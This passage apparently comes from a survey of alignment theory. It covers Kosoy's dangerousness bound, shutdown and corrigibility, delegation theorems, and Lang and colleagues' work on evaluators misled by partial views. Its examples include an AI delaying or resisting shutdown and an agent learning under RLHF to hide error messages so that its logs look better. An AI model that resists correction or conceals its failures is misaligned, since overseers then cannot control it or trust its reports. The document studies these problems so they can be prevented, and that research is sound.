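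Kosoy wants dangerousness to be low for every possible S, which is a strict requirement. If the whole 5% risk falls on the first day and the update arrives that evening, the robot has earned only 1 point against an expected loss of 4, so its dangerousness is 3. Requiring dangerousness to be at most zero would forbid the tidying, even though it is worthwhile over ten days, so Kosoy asks for a reasonable bound instead. For users who change their minds, she replaces the difference with a sum of Bellman errors before S, each judged by the user's beliefs and values at the time.

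Carroll and colleagues propose a related test called unambiguous desirability. An AI passes if every reward function the person could come to have ranks its policy at least as high as doing nothing. This avoids deciding which changes are legitimate, but in Bob's case only doing nothing passes. They compared eight possible goals for an AI whose user can change, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious. Dangerousness is less strict because it doesn't let every possible future self rule out a policy, but it can give the wrong answer if the user's present beliefs are bad.

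### Can an AI know that it is safe?

Kosoy argues that an AI could keep its dangerousness low even without an accurate model of the user. It can treat the user's beliefs as a list of questions and answers, predict the answers to questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and check its predictions. If it predicts 300 answers in a row correctly, it can be about 95% confident that it would get fewer than 1% of questions from that distribution wrong. This requires no assumption about how the user thinks, except that their answers don't change in the meantime. The AI could then take only actions that this tested information shows to be safe, and follow the baseline whenever it can't predict well enough.

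People's answers can also depend on the order of the questions. Kosoy expects this to do little harm, because if someone's beliefs support several equally plausible interpretations, learning any one of them should be good enough. A bigger weakness is that a robot with a 1% error rate on random questions may still be wrong about the one question that matters. It could predict hundreds of answers about the shed correctly but wrongly assume that the owner doesn't want the seeds.

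If the approach worked, developers would need a regret bound only to show that an AI was good at its job, not to show that it was safe. They could use a powerful AI that nobody understood, as long as it supplied a formal proof that each action kept dangerousness low. A simple program could check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote them. Kosoy warns that the untrusted part of the system might still do harm by creating hostile programs. She thinks Turing reinforcement learning could prevent this if the AI at the system's core has low dangerousness and is too weak to create superhuman hostile programs without the computing power around it.

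### Switching the AI off

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it doesn't resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. Kosoy uses shutdown as an example of what low dangerousness would mean in practice. The AI can comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without doing lasting damage, or resist offensively by doing something irreversible to make the user stop trying. The baseline is to comply, and the user's stated beliefs favor the shutdown.

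Suppose the user loses 1 point for each hour that shutdown is delayed and 500 for irreversible harm, and the AI's dangerousness can be at most 3. The AI can then delay shutdown for no more than three hours, and the probability that it resists offensively can be at most 0.6%. Kosoy considers this much more corrigible than cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which guarantees nothing if the AI has the wrong model of the user. But three hours may be too long in an emergency, and the argument relies on the user's beliefs favoring shutdown. A user who wrongly trusted the AI might never try to shut it down.

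As a further safeguard, Kosoy suggests giving the AI a hypothesis, W, that all its other assumptions are wrong and it should shut down immediately. If W is true, shutting down is worth far more than anything else. The AI also assumes that the user understands the question "W?" perfectly, without any annotation. It doesn't have to wait for anyone to ask the question. It shuts down as soon as it thinks there is more than a set probability that the user would answer yes at any later time when they are not corrupted.

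An AI might avoid this rule by deciding that almost every future user will be corrupted. Kosoy therefore designs the AI's prior so that corrupted futures favor shutdown too. W can also trigger a shutdown when the AI observes something that its normal assumptions can't explain. If W starts at 0.1% and the AI sees a pattern that is 100 times as likely under W, W's probability rises to about 9%, which could be enough to make the AI shut down if the threshold is 5%.

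The safeguard fails if the user would recognize the problem only after a disaster, such as the AI releasing harmful programs. A command to undo everything and then shut down would be better, but nobody knows how to define "undo everything" precisely. Kosoy presents W as extra protection for an AI that is already close to safe. Any plan for correcting a flawed AI has to assume that some part of the AI works, and this one assumes that the AI understands one question correctly.

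### The problem of unheard rebuttals

Kosoy also gives a strong argument against her own hopes for a dangerousness bound. An AI can become confident that a user would give a particular answer, but no number of trials can rule out a rebuttal that would change the user's mind. If Dialogic RL needs debate to make answers reliable, the AI would have to rule out every such rebuttal.

Suppose the owner says the robot can throw out the jar of beans, and 300 random counterarguments fail to change their mind. The robot can conclude that fewer than 1% of such arguments would work. That guarantee only covers typical rebuttals, though, and the outcome of a debate depends on the best one. The 301st argument might be that the beans exist nowhere else, and a debate opponent would look for that argument.

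The objection is weakest when the debate is only about whether an annotation translates a formula correctly, because a program can sometimes check this. It is much stronger when the debate is about what the user wants. An AI could fall back on the baseline whenever an unheard argument might matter, but if that were nearly always the case, the AI would be safe but not very useful.

### Doing no worse than the user alone

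Kosoy later proposed a similar requirement, the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse, by the user's beliefs, than letting the user handle them alone. Write υ for a hypothesis about the world and the user, ζ for the AI's prior over these hypotheses, and V_υ(T) for the value the user would place on the situation at the time T when someone measures the outcome. For every choice of T, the principle requires

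$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon \sim \zeta}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[V_\upsilon(T)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

The maximum stops gains under one hypothesis from making up for losses under another. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the AI's action would gain the user 20 points under one and lose them 10 under the other. The user gains 5 points on average, but the left side of the formula counts only the loss and also comes to 5, so the AI must not act if ε is 1.

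Kosoy sketched how an AI might meet this requirement while helping with a hard task. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail by various dates if they work alone. An AI that simply maximized the reported chance of success might get the user drunk, which would make them more optimistic without improving their actual chances. The AI instead applies quantilization to things the user might do themselves in the near future. If the user sees only a 0.1% chance of failing this week, and being corrupted counts as failing, an AI that picks from the best 10% of plans for the week has at most a 1% chance of corrupting them. If the user's prospects have improved by the end of the week, the AI repeats the process.

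The risk still adds up to as much as 10% over ten such weeks. A commenter also pointed out that people often misjudge the best chess moves, so an AI limited in this way would miss them. Kosoy agreed that it would play worse than an unrestricted AI but thought it might be good enough. She offered quantilization only to show that the requirement can be met, and said that better strategies might exist.

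### What has been proved about asking for help

No one has proved a dangerousness bound for Dialogic RL, but there are theorems about a simpler way to avoid irreversible mistakes, in which an AI hands difficult decisions to a person.

In Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knows how the world works and what is valuable, but the AI knows neither. At any time, the AI can hand control to the advisor and watch what they do. Kosoy proved that such an AI eventually gets nearly all the achievable value as it plans further ahead, even in a world with traps, provided the truth is among its hypotheses.

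She illustrates this with three actions. One leads to a trap where the AI never gets any reward again, one earns nothing this round, and one earns 1 point. The AI doesn't know which is which. The advisor almost never chooses the trap but chooses the good action only slightly more often than the useless one, so an AI that always delegated would get about half the possible reward. Instead, the AI delegates for a while, notes which action the advisor chooses most often, and takes that action from then on. If it plans about t rounds ahead, it needs on the order of t^(2/3) delegations. Leaving out constants, that is 10,000 delegations in a million rounds, or 1%.

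The advisor has to be extremely careful. In the example, their probability of choosing the trap must shrink faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when t is only 1,000. The theorem allows for an advisor who could become corrupted, but such an advisor must act as if the AI would do the worst possible thing after any corruption. Kosoy calls this much too strong.

A corollary covers advisors who have beliefs about the world but don't know the truth. If the AI's prior treats these beliefs as well calibrated, the AI eventually does about as well as the policy that is best according to the advisor's beliefs. This is close to the goal of low subjective regret, but the AI reaches it by watching what the advisor does, not by asking what they believe.

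*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires less of the advisor, who must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. The AI keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and drops those that become too unlikely. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates to the advisor.

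For γ close enough to 1, regret as a share of the best possible return is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 therefore cuts this bound by about two-thirds. The AI can eventually do much better than its advisor. However, the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the bound becomes more than 30 times larger with ten times as many hypotheses. The reward function is given in advance, so the theorem is about safe exploration, not learning values.

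Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues removed the limit on the number of states in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). This matters because a real AI rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent never sees rewards, but it can ask a mentor to show what the mentor would do. They proved that both its regret and its number of requests are sublinear, meaning that each, divided by the total number of steps, approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

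The agent first works out what it would do on its own. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, took the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks for help. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions of the mentor. The method relies on local generalization, the assumption that what the mentor did in one situation works almost as well in a similar one. If s and s′ are two situations, π^m is the mentor's policy and μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, then for some constant L

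$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

The agent must also see everything relevant about its situation, measure similarity perfectly, and know a class of policies that is simple enough and includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

Their bounds on regret and requests both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows the bound on requests, leaving out constants.

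| Dimensions | Share of a million steps on which the agent may ask | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it does not provide a usable method, because a household robot needs far more than ten numbers to describe a room. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of requests considerably.

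Their regret also compares the agent with the mentor rather than with the best policy. An agent with a mediocre mentor can therefore satisfy the theorem by performing only as well as the mentor, whereas the agent in Kosoy's 2019 paper can outperform its advisor.

Neither that paper nor Plaut and colleagues' theorem allows for a person whose judgment changes during the process. The mentor's policy is fixed, and asking them questions can't change it. Dialogic RL needs a guarantee for someone like the owner of the violin, who may give a different answer next month, perhaps because the question changed their mind. An owner can also answer questions about outcomes they wouldn't know how to bring about, while a mentor can teach only what they can do.

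## Inferring values when the evaluator's beliefs are known

Dialogic RL is meant to prevent wrong answers by making sure the user understands the question. Another approach is to expect that evaluators will sometimes misjudge what they see, and to use knowledge of their mistakes to interpret their ratings.

The simplest case is the simulated robot hand that evaluators praised because it seemed to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. The fix worked because the researchers had noticed that the hand only appeared to grasp the ball, and they had an easy way to make this visible.

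Lang and Forré suggest using the misleading feedback. Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluators' praise as approval of what really happened, a hand hovering in front of a ball. Developers who know what the evaluators believed can instead treat it as approval of grasping the ball.

### When looking good and being good come apart

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the first formal version of this idea. In their model, the evaluator doesn't see the trajectory s but only an observation o, such as a video or a log file. The evaluator knows that this view is incomplete and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind it. They then judge the observation by the average return G over those trajectories:

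$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

If evaluators compare enough pairs of observations, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs up to a constant. It then trains the AI to make its behavior look as good as possible, which ensures good behavior only when appearances are reliable.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent has installed the drivers for a graphics chip, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points because the evaluator dislikes it more than an open one. The evaluator reads only the log. A successful installation always leaves a message, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have failed and hidden the error.

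The table gives the average true and apparent returns in two cases. In case 1, the installation has a 50% chance of working, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log conceals a failure. In case 2, these figures are 10% and 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | Case 1, true | Case 1, apparent | Case 2, true | Case 2, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
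| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the agent should try to install CUDA openly, but RLHF will teach it to hide errors. An open failure is worth −4, and the evaluator rates it correctly. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator rates the log −2 because they think the agent may simply have stopped. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs even though the evaluator already assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure. That probability would have to exceed 83% for an open failure to score better.

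In case 2, the installation will almost certainly fail and the agent should stop. But a very suspicious evaluator would take the silent log as a sign of a concealed failure, so the agent makes a hopeless attempt and displays the error to prove that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

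The exact definitions use two averages. For a policy π, let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which they underestimate it. If J is the policy's true average return and J_obs its apparent one, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best policy and has a higher E⁺. It shows overjustification if it is worse than the best policy and has a lower E⁻. Neither definition depends on what the AI intends, so an agent that has merely learned which commands earn high ratings can meet both.

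Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF goes wrong in this setting, at least one of the two must occur. They assume that each state always produces the same observation, that the truly best policy doesn't look best, and that RLHF picks one that looks best but isn't. Moving from the best policy to the one RLHF picks raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side of the equation rises. The right side can rise only if overestimation increases or underestimation decreases. In case 1, it rises from 0 to 1.5 through overestimation alone. In case 2, it rises from −5.4 to 0 because the evaluator no longer underestimates the agent.

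Telling evaluators to be more suspicious is a common remedy for deceptive inflation. It can work, but if evaluators are too suspicious, the AI will waste effort proving that it behaved well.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Developers who know B can do better by looking for a return function whose averages under the evaluator's beliefs match the ratings, instead of assuming that each rating describes the trajectory that occurred. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had set. They used the two CUDA cases and two versions of a similar task, in which the agent installs the NumPy library. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent prints a long report. The evaluator would rather not read that report, so the agent should install the library without printing it.

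Ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behavior in all four cases. When the evaluator was 90% sure that a silent log meant NumPy was installed, the agent didn't install it. When the evaluator was 10% sure, the agent installed it and printed the report. The corrected method taught the agent to install NumPy quietly in both versions, and to stop after installing the drivers in the second CUDA case. But in the first CUDA case, it still taught the agent to hide errors.

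The method failed there because a successful installation of CUDA leaves the same message whether or not the agent had chosen to hide errors. We can learn only the average value of the two outcomes from the ratings. Suppose the evaluator thinks both are equally likely and judges the log to be worth 11 points. Each outcome could be worth 11, but the ratings would be the same if success with errors shown were worth 1 and success with errors hidden were worth 21. An AI that settled on the second pair of values would have an even stronger incentive to hide errors. More ratings of the same logs can't distinguish these possibilities. Lang and colleagues call the differences that feedback can't resolve the "ambiguity". The second CUDA case had ambiguity too, and they attribute the method's success there to luck.

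Four tiny tasks with a simulated evaluator show that the correction can work when someone supplies the right beliefs, but not that anyone could find out what real evaluators believe.

### A model built from features

Describing those beliefs would be impractical if evaluators gave a probability to every trajectory. A run of 20 steps with ten possible states per step has up to 10²⁰ trajectories, and nobody watching a robot thinks about more than a few of them. Lang and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that people form expectations about the features of a situation that matter to them. Lang and Forré's human belief model formalizes this suggestion and has four parts.

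| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | What the evaluator cares about | "Grasped" and "tidy" |
| Ontology, λ | How strongly each feature is present in each trajectory | A faked but tidy grasp is (0, 1) |
| Feature beliefs, ε | How strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present in what they see | The same grasp on video is (1, 1) |
| Valid reward objects, V | Which lists of feature values the evaluator might have | Any two numbers |

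A reward object is a list w that gives the value of each feature. "Ontology" has a narrower meaning here than in the discussion of ontological crises, because λ is a function that translates trajectories into the evaluator's concepts.

The model has two return functions, one for a trajectory ξ and one for a view x:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, w_i \qquad\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(x) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i(x)\, w_i$$

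The AI should maximize G, but the evaluator's ratings follow G_obs. Both use the same list w, because a person who is wrong about whether the ball is in the hand still wants it there just as much. Developers can therefore work out w from the evaluator's ratings and beliefs, and apply it to what really happened.

Suppose an evaluator believes that one video shows a hand that has grasped the ball and kept the table tidy, and rates it 5. They believe that another video shows a tidy table but no grasp, and rate it 1. If w₁ is the value of "grasped" and w₂ the value of "tidy", then

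$$w_1 + w_2 = 5, \qquad w_2 = 1$$

so grasping the ball is worth 4 and tidiness is worth 1. Now suppose the grasp in the first video was a fake. What the robot did in that video had true features of (0, 1), so it was worth 1. Ordinary feedback would credit it with 5, and the robot would have no reason ever to touch the ball.

Beliefs can be partial. An evaluator who is half convinced that the ball is in the hand has a belief of 0.5 for "grasped" and should rate a tidy attempt at 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3.

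### What the ratings leave open

If the evaluator had rated only the first video, the two values would have to add up to 5, but nothing else would be known about them. All the following values fit that rating perfectly.

| "Grasped" | "Tidy" | Worth of a real, tidy grasp | Worth of a faked, tidy grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | −2 |

The evaluator never saw a real grasp, but they believed the faked one was real. Their rating therefore determines the value of a real grasp and leaves the value of the faked one completely undetermined.

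Lang and Forré derive a general expression for this uncertainty. Let the rows of a matrix E be the evaluator's beliefs about each view, and let the rows of a matrix Λ be the true features of each trajectory. If the evaluator's values are w, their ratings are Ew and the true returns are Λw. Now take other valid values, w + d. They predict the same ratings exactly when

$$E(w + d) = Ew, \quad \text{that is,} \quad Ed = 0$$

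The kernel of E, written ker E, is the set of all changes d that satisfy this equation, and so the set of changes that no rating can detect. Each of them alters the returns by Λd. If V is a linear subspace, so that sums and multiples of valid lists are also valid, then d must itself lie in V. Conversely, adding any undetectable change in V to w gives another valid list that fits all the ratings. The ambiguity is therefore

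$$\Lambda(\ker E \cap V) = \{\Lambda d : d \in V,\ Ed = 0\}$$

With only the first video, E has the single row (1, 1), so the undetectable changes have the form (a, −a), which raises the value of "grasped" by a and lowers the value of "tidy" by the same amount. A real, tidy grasp has features (1, 1), so its worth changes by a − a = 0. A faked, tidy grasp has features (0, 1), so its worth changes by −a, which can be any number.

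The formula starts with Λ because some undetectable changes are harmless. If an evaluator also cared whether the ball was made of gold, but no robot would ever handle one that was, the ratings would leave the value of gold unknown. This wouldn't affect the value of anything the robot could do.

### Completeness

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. When any list of values is valid, this happens exactly when the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of beliefs that the evaluator has formed about some view. The weights may be negative. If the weights for a trajectory ξ are c₁, c₂ and so on, its worth follows directly from the ratings:

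$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_k c_k\, \varepsilon(x_k) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad G(\xi) = \sum_k c_k\, G_{\text{obs}}(x_k)$$

For example, nobody rated a robot that really grasped the ball but made a mess. Its features are (1, 0), which is the belief about the first video minus the belief about the second, so its worth must be the first rating minus the second, 5 − 1 = 4. If a trajectory's features are not a linear combination of the evaluator's beliefs about the rated videos, some change in w will alter its worth without changing any rating.

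The evaluator's beliefs can meet this condition even if they are wrong. Suppose an evaluator's view is so misleading that they think the ball is in the hand exactly when it isn't. They would rate a faked, tidy grasp 5 and a real, tidy one 1, so ordinary RLHF would train the robot to fake every grasp. But their beliefs about these two grasps are (1, 1) and (0, 1), as in the original example, so developers who know those beliefs will still infer the correct values of 4 and 1. If an evaluator with perfect eyesight sees only tidy grasps, however, developers can't infer the value of tidiness. The evaluator's beliefs must vary in enough independent ways, which takes at least as many ratings as there are features whose values are unknown.

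Lang and Forré illustrate the problem with an evaluator who rates a working computer program 6 without noticing a vulnerability that would let an attacker break in. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program they rate, their beliefs about that feature are always 0, and their feedback fits any penalty for vulnerabilities, including none. But if they spot the same kind of vulnerability in a shorter program that works just as well and rate it −2, that single rating is enough to infer that the penalty is 8 points and that the first program was really worth −2 too. The method's most attractive feature is that people could teach an AI to avoid mistakes in long programs by rating short ones that they can understand.

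Developers can also reduce ambiguity by ruling out some values in advance. If they know that the evaluator cares four times as much about the grasp as about tidiness, the only valid lists have the form (4c, c), and they can work out from the rating of 5 for the first video alone that c is 1. But the inferred values then depend heavily on the assumption. If the developers had wrongly assumed that the two features mattered equally, they would have inferred a value of 2.5 for each from the same rating, and would have thought the faked grasp was worth 2.5 instead of 1.

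Completeness means that the ratings determine the true returns. Faithfulness is the reverse condition. A belief model is faithful if the true returns determine the ratings, so that two lists of values which agree about every possible trajectory also lead to the same feedback:

$$\ker \Lambda \cap V \subseteq \ker E$$

Inferring values from ratings can fail when evaluators believe in things that never happen. Someone who thinks a well-kept orchard pleases the spirits of their ancestors may rate the gardener highly for that reason. No trajectory contains a pleased spirit, so the value the evaluator places on pleasing spirits affects their ratings but not the true return of anything the gardener does. Two people who want the same work from the gardener could therefore rate it differently. If developers leave the spirits out of their model of the evaluator's beliefs, they will attribute the higher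 rating to some other feature, such as neat rows of trees.

### Are values a weighted sum?

The two return functions add up the values of the features, but people's values often depend on combinations of features. Suppose the evaluator cares about tidiness only if the robot has grasped the ball, and rates a grasp with a tidy table 5, a grasp with a messy table 2, and a tidy table with no grasp 0. Given only the ratings of 5 and 0, the model would assign 5 to grasping and 0 to tidiness, so it would overvalue the grasp with a messy table by 3 points.

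Lang and Forré have a good answer in principle, because developers can always add features. With a third feature for "both grasped and tidy", values of 2, 0 and 3 reproduce all three ratings. Developers could even give every trajectory its own feature, and then any return function would be a weighted sum of features. With this trivial model, the theory reduces to the 2024 one. The evaluator's feature beliefs become a probability for each trajectory, and the formula for the ambiguity becomes the one Lang and colleagues found.

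Each extra feature requires more feedback, because its value must also be inferred. Finding the third value takes a third rating, for instance of a messy grasp. Ten features that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and an evaluator who valued every combination differently would have to form at least that many independent beliefs. The method is therefore practical only if a fairly short list of features describes people's values. Linearity matters for this reason, and is not really an assumption about the values themselves.

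### Noisy ratings

The theory also assumes that developers know G_obs exactly. Comparisons would reveal only the differences in G_obs between views, and even that would require unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who chose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Comparing the two videos would show that a grasp is worth 4 but not what tidiness is worth, so the robot would learn to grasp the ball but not whether to clear up afterwards.

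Lang and colleagues concede that people don't choose in this way. They defend the assumption as optimistic, since the failures they prove would probably be at least as bad with real evaluators. The argument is sound for their warnings about RLHF, but not for the correction, which needs accurate ratings. Lang and Forré leave a theory for approximate feedback to later work.

How much a small error matters depends on how different the evaluator's beliefs are. In the original example, if the second video received 1.2 instead of 1, the inferred value of a grasp would fall from 4 to 3.8. But suppose that the evaluator had been 90% sure of a grasp in the second video. An accurate rating would then be 0.9 × 4 + 1 = 4.6. If they gave it 4.8, the same error of 0.2, developers would solve

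$$w_1 + w_2 = 5, \qquad 0.9\,w_1 + w_2 = 4.8$$

and conclude that a grasp was worth only 2 and tidiness 3. Both sets of ratings meet the condition for completeness, so a complete model can still be nearly useless in practice. Mistakes about the beliefs themselves have a similar effect. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough mistakes cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but their bound also grows as the beliefs become harder to tell apart.

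### Missing features

If developers overlook something the evaluator cares about, they can infer the wrong values without any visible sign of error. Suppose the evaluator also cares whether the robot handles the ball gently, and a grasp is really worth 2 points, tidiness 1 and gentleness 2. The evaluator believes the first video shows a gentle, tidy grasp and rates it 5, and again rates the second video 1. Developers who have never thought of gentleness will again calculate that a grasp is worth 4. They will score a rough, tidy grasp 5 when it is worth 3, and the robot may crush the ball.

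The developers can't detect the mistake from two ratings, because two unknown values can always be chosen to fit them, but a third rating could expose it. If the evaluator sees a rough, tidy grasp and rates it 3, the developers have two views with the same listed beliefs but different ratings, which is impossible if the list is complete and the ratings are exact. In practice, they would have to decide whether the difference came from a missing feature or from noise. They would find the problem only if the evaluator happened to see a rough grasp and noticed that it was rough.

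### Beliefs that change during training

An evaluator's beliefs about a view depend partly on how they expect the AI to behave. Lang and colleagues point out that if an evaluator knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J for that policy, and on average there would be nothing to correct. Real evaluators have only a rough idea of the policy, and training keeps changing it.

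In the CUDA example, developers can infer the wrong values if they are wrong about the evaluator's suspicion. A hidden failure is 6 points worse than stopping after the drivers. An evaluator with 50% suspicion values a silent log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, and developers who know the level of suspicion can recover the 6 points. If the evaluator's suspicion then falls to 10%, they value the same log at 0.4. Developers who still assume 50% will conclude that a hidden failure is only 1.2 points worse than stopping. If suspicion had instead risen to 90%, they would have concluded that it was 10.8 points worse. The mistake caused by growing trust is the dangerous one. An AI that hides its failures well could cause it, because an evaluator who never sees a failure has good reason to become more trusting.

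Evaluators' preferences may also depend on what they think the AI in training is capable of, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proposes. For instance, if a video ends with the robot's hand open just above the ball, someone who thinks the robot is competent will assume that it is about to succeed, while someone who thinks it is clumsy will expect it to knock the ball off the table. They may rate the video differently even if they have the same values and agree about everything in it. A belief model could include a feature for what will probably happen next, but developers would need to know what each evaluator expected at the time of each rating.

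Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator whose values never change. Their model can correct for someone who misjudges what the robot did, but it can't represent someone whose wants change from one month to the next, like the person in Kosoy's later work.

### Who knows what the evaluator believed?

We can't infer an evaluator's beliefs from their ratings alone. If an evaluator gives 5 to a faked, tidy grasp, they may have believed the grasp was real and value grasping at 4. Or they may have recognized the fake and care only about tidiness, which they value at 5. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without further assumptions, no learner can infer both a person's values and how they make choices from the choices alone. Demski faced the same problem with the homeowner who buys flood insurance.

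Developers therefore need separate evidence, and could ask evaluators whether they thought the ball was in the hand. This seems workable for a few concrete features, but less promising when evaluators can't say what they were responding to. Wu's participants explained choices they had not made, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on such reports.

The method needs the true features as well as the believed ones. To give the faked grasp a value of 1, the software has to detect that the hand was empty, which is easy in a simulation because it tracks the ball's exact position. But developers who can detect fakes could often just tell the evaluator, as OpenAI in effect did with its white lines, and get accurate ratings without modeling beliefs. The correction is more useful when the ratings already exist, when there are too many trajectories for people to review, or when the information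 is in a form that people can't understand. In the last case, developers may not be able to write down the true features themselves, so Lang and Forré go on to look for less exact belief models that could be built from the internal representations of large AI models.

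## When the evaluator's beliefs are known only roughly

No developer could list every feature an evaluator uses to judge an AI's work. Lang and Forré prove that developers can still infer the right values from a different set of features, as long as it can express everything the evaluator's own features can.

### Covering the true model

Suppose the developers don't know that the robot hand's evaluator cares only about a grasped ball, worth 4, and a tidy table, worth 1. Their software can tell a tight grip from a loose one, so they use three features: "held tightly", "held loosely" and "tidy". If they value these at 4, 4 and 1, they give every attempt the same value the evaluator would, and they also predict the ratings correctly.

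One belief model covers another if a match like this exists for every value function the evaluator might have. As before, Λ stands for the features each trajectory really has, E for what the evaluator believes about each view, and V for the valid lists of values. A hat marks the developers' version of each. Their model covers the true one if

$$\text{for every } w \in V \text{ there is a } \hat{w} \in \hat{V} \text{ with } \hat{\Lambda}\hat{w} = \Lambda w \ \text{ and } \ \hat{E}\hat{w} = Ew$$

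The first equation makes the true returns agree and the second makes the feedback agree. The same list ŵ has to satisfy both.

Lang and Forré prove that a covering model can be used in place of the true one if it is also complete, meaning that the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns. Since the model covers the true one, at least one list ŵ gives both the evaluator's ratings and the true returns. Completeness then ensures that every other list that fits the ratings gives the same returns, so developers can use any of them.

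In the example, the evaluator might give 5 to a tight grip over a tidy table, 1 to a tidy table with no grip, and 4 to a loose grip over a messy table. These ratings fit only if a tight grip is worth 4, a loose grip 4 and a tidy table 1. Without the third rating, a loose grip could be worth anything. Someone who knew that the evaluator doesn't distinguish between grips would have needed only the first two ratings.

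A richer model covers more evaluators but needs more feedback to be complete. A model with a separate feature for every trajectory covers any evaluator whose beliefs are consistent, but it could need as many ratings as there are trajectories. A model with only the features "held tightly" and "tidy" is complete after two ratings, but it treats a loosely held ball as one that isn't held.

The theorem can't supply information that the feedback lacks. If a complete model covers the true one, the true one must be complete too. Developers also can't check directly whether their model covers the evaluator's, which they don't know. If no list of values comes close to fitting the ratings, something is wrong with the model, but a good fit doesn't prove it is right.

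### Keeping the model small with symmetry

Lang and Forré give an example of how symmetry can reduce the number of features a model needs. A hand and a button can each be in any of ten positions along a rail. A model with one feature for each arrangement has 100 features and needs at least 100 ratings. If moving the hand and the button together makes no difference to the evaluator, only their relative position matters, and 19 features are enough. If it also doesn't matter which side of the button the hand is on, the model needs only ten features, one for each possible distance.

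The developers still don't have to know whether the evaluator wants the hand on the button or is satisfied when it is close, because the ten features can express either preference. But the developers have to be right about the symmetry. If there is a hot stove at one end of the rail and the evaluator wants the hand kept away from it, the smaller model no longer covers the evaluator's.

### Translating between two sets of concepts

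Covering is easier to recognize as a translation. Suppose a matrix Φ turns the developers' features into the evaluator's, both for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes:

$$\lambda(\xi) = \Phi\,\hat{\lambda}(\xi), \qquad \varepsilon(x) = \Phi\,\hat{\varepsilon}(x)$$

For the robot hand, "grasped" is "held tightly" plus "held loosely", and "tidy" is unchanged, so

$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{w} = \Phi^{\top} w = \Phi^{\top}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

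Lang and Forré call such a translation a morphism. If one exists, the developers' model covers the evaluator's, provided the developers haven't ruled out the translated values. When neither model rules out any values, coverage also implies that a morphism exists, because Φ can be built row by row. A covering model has a list of values that reproduces the returns and ratings of someone who cares only about grasping, and that list is the first row. The list for someone who cares only about tidiness is the second row.

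The equation for beliefs is harder to satisfy. Suppose a video shows a loose grip, and the evaluator is only half convinced that the hand is holding the ball. If the developers record a belief of 1 in "held loosely", the translation gives a belief of 1 in "grasped", which is wrong. They have to record 0.5, so they still need to know how people interpret loose grips.

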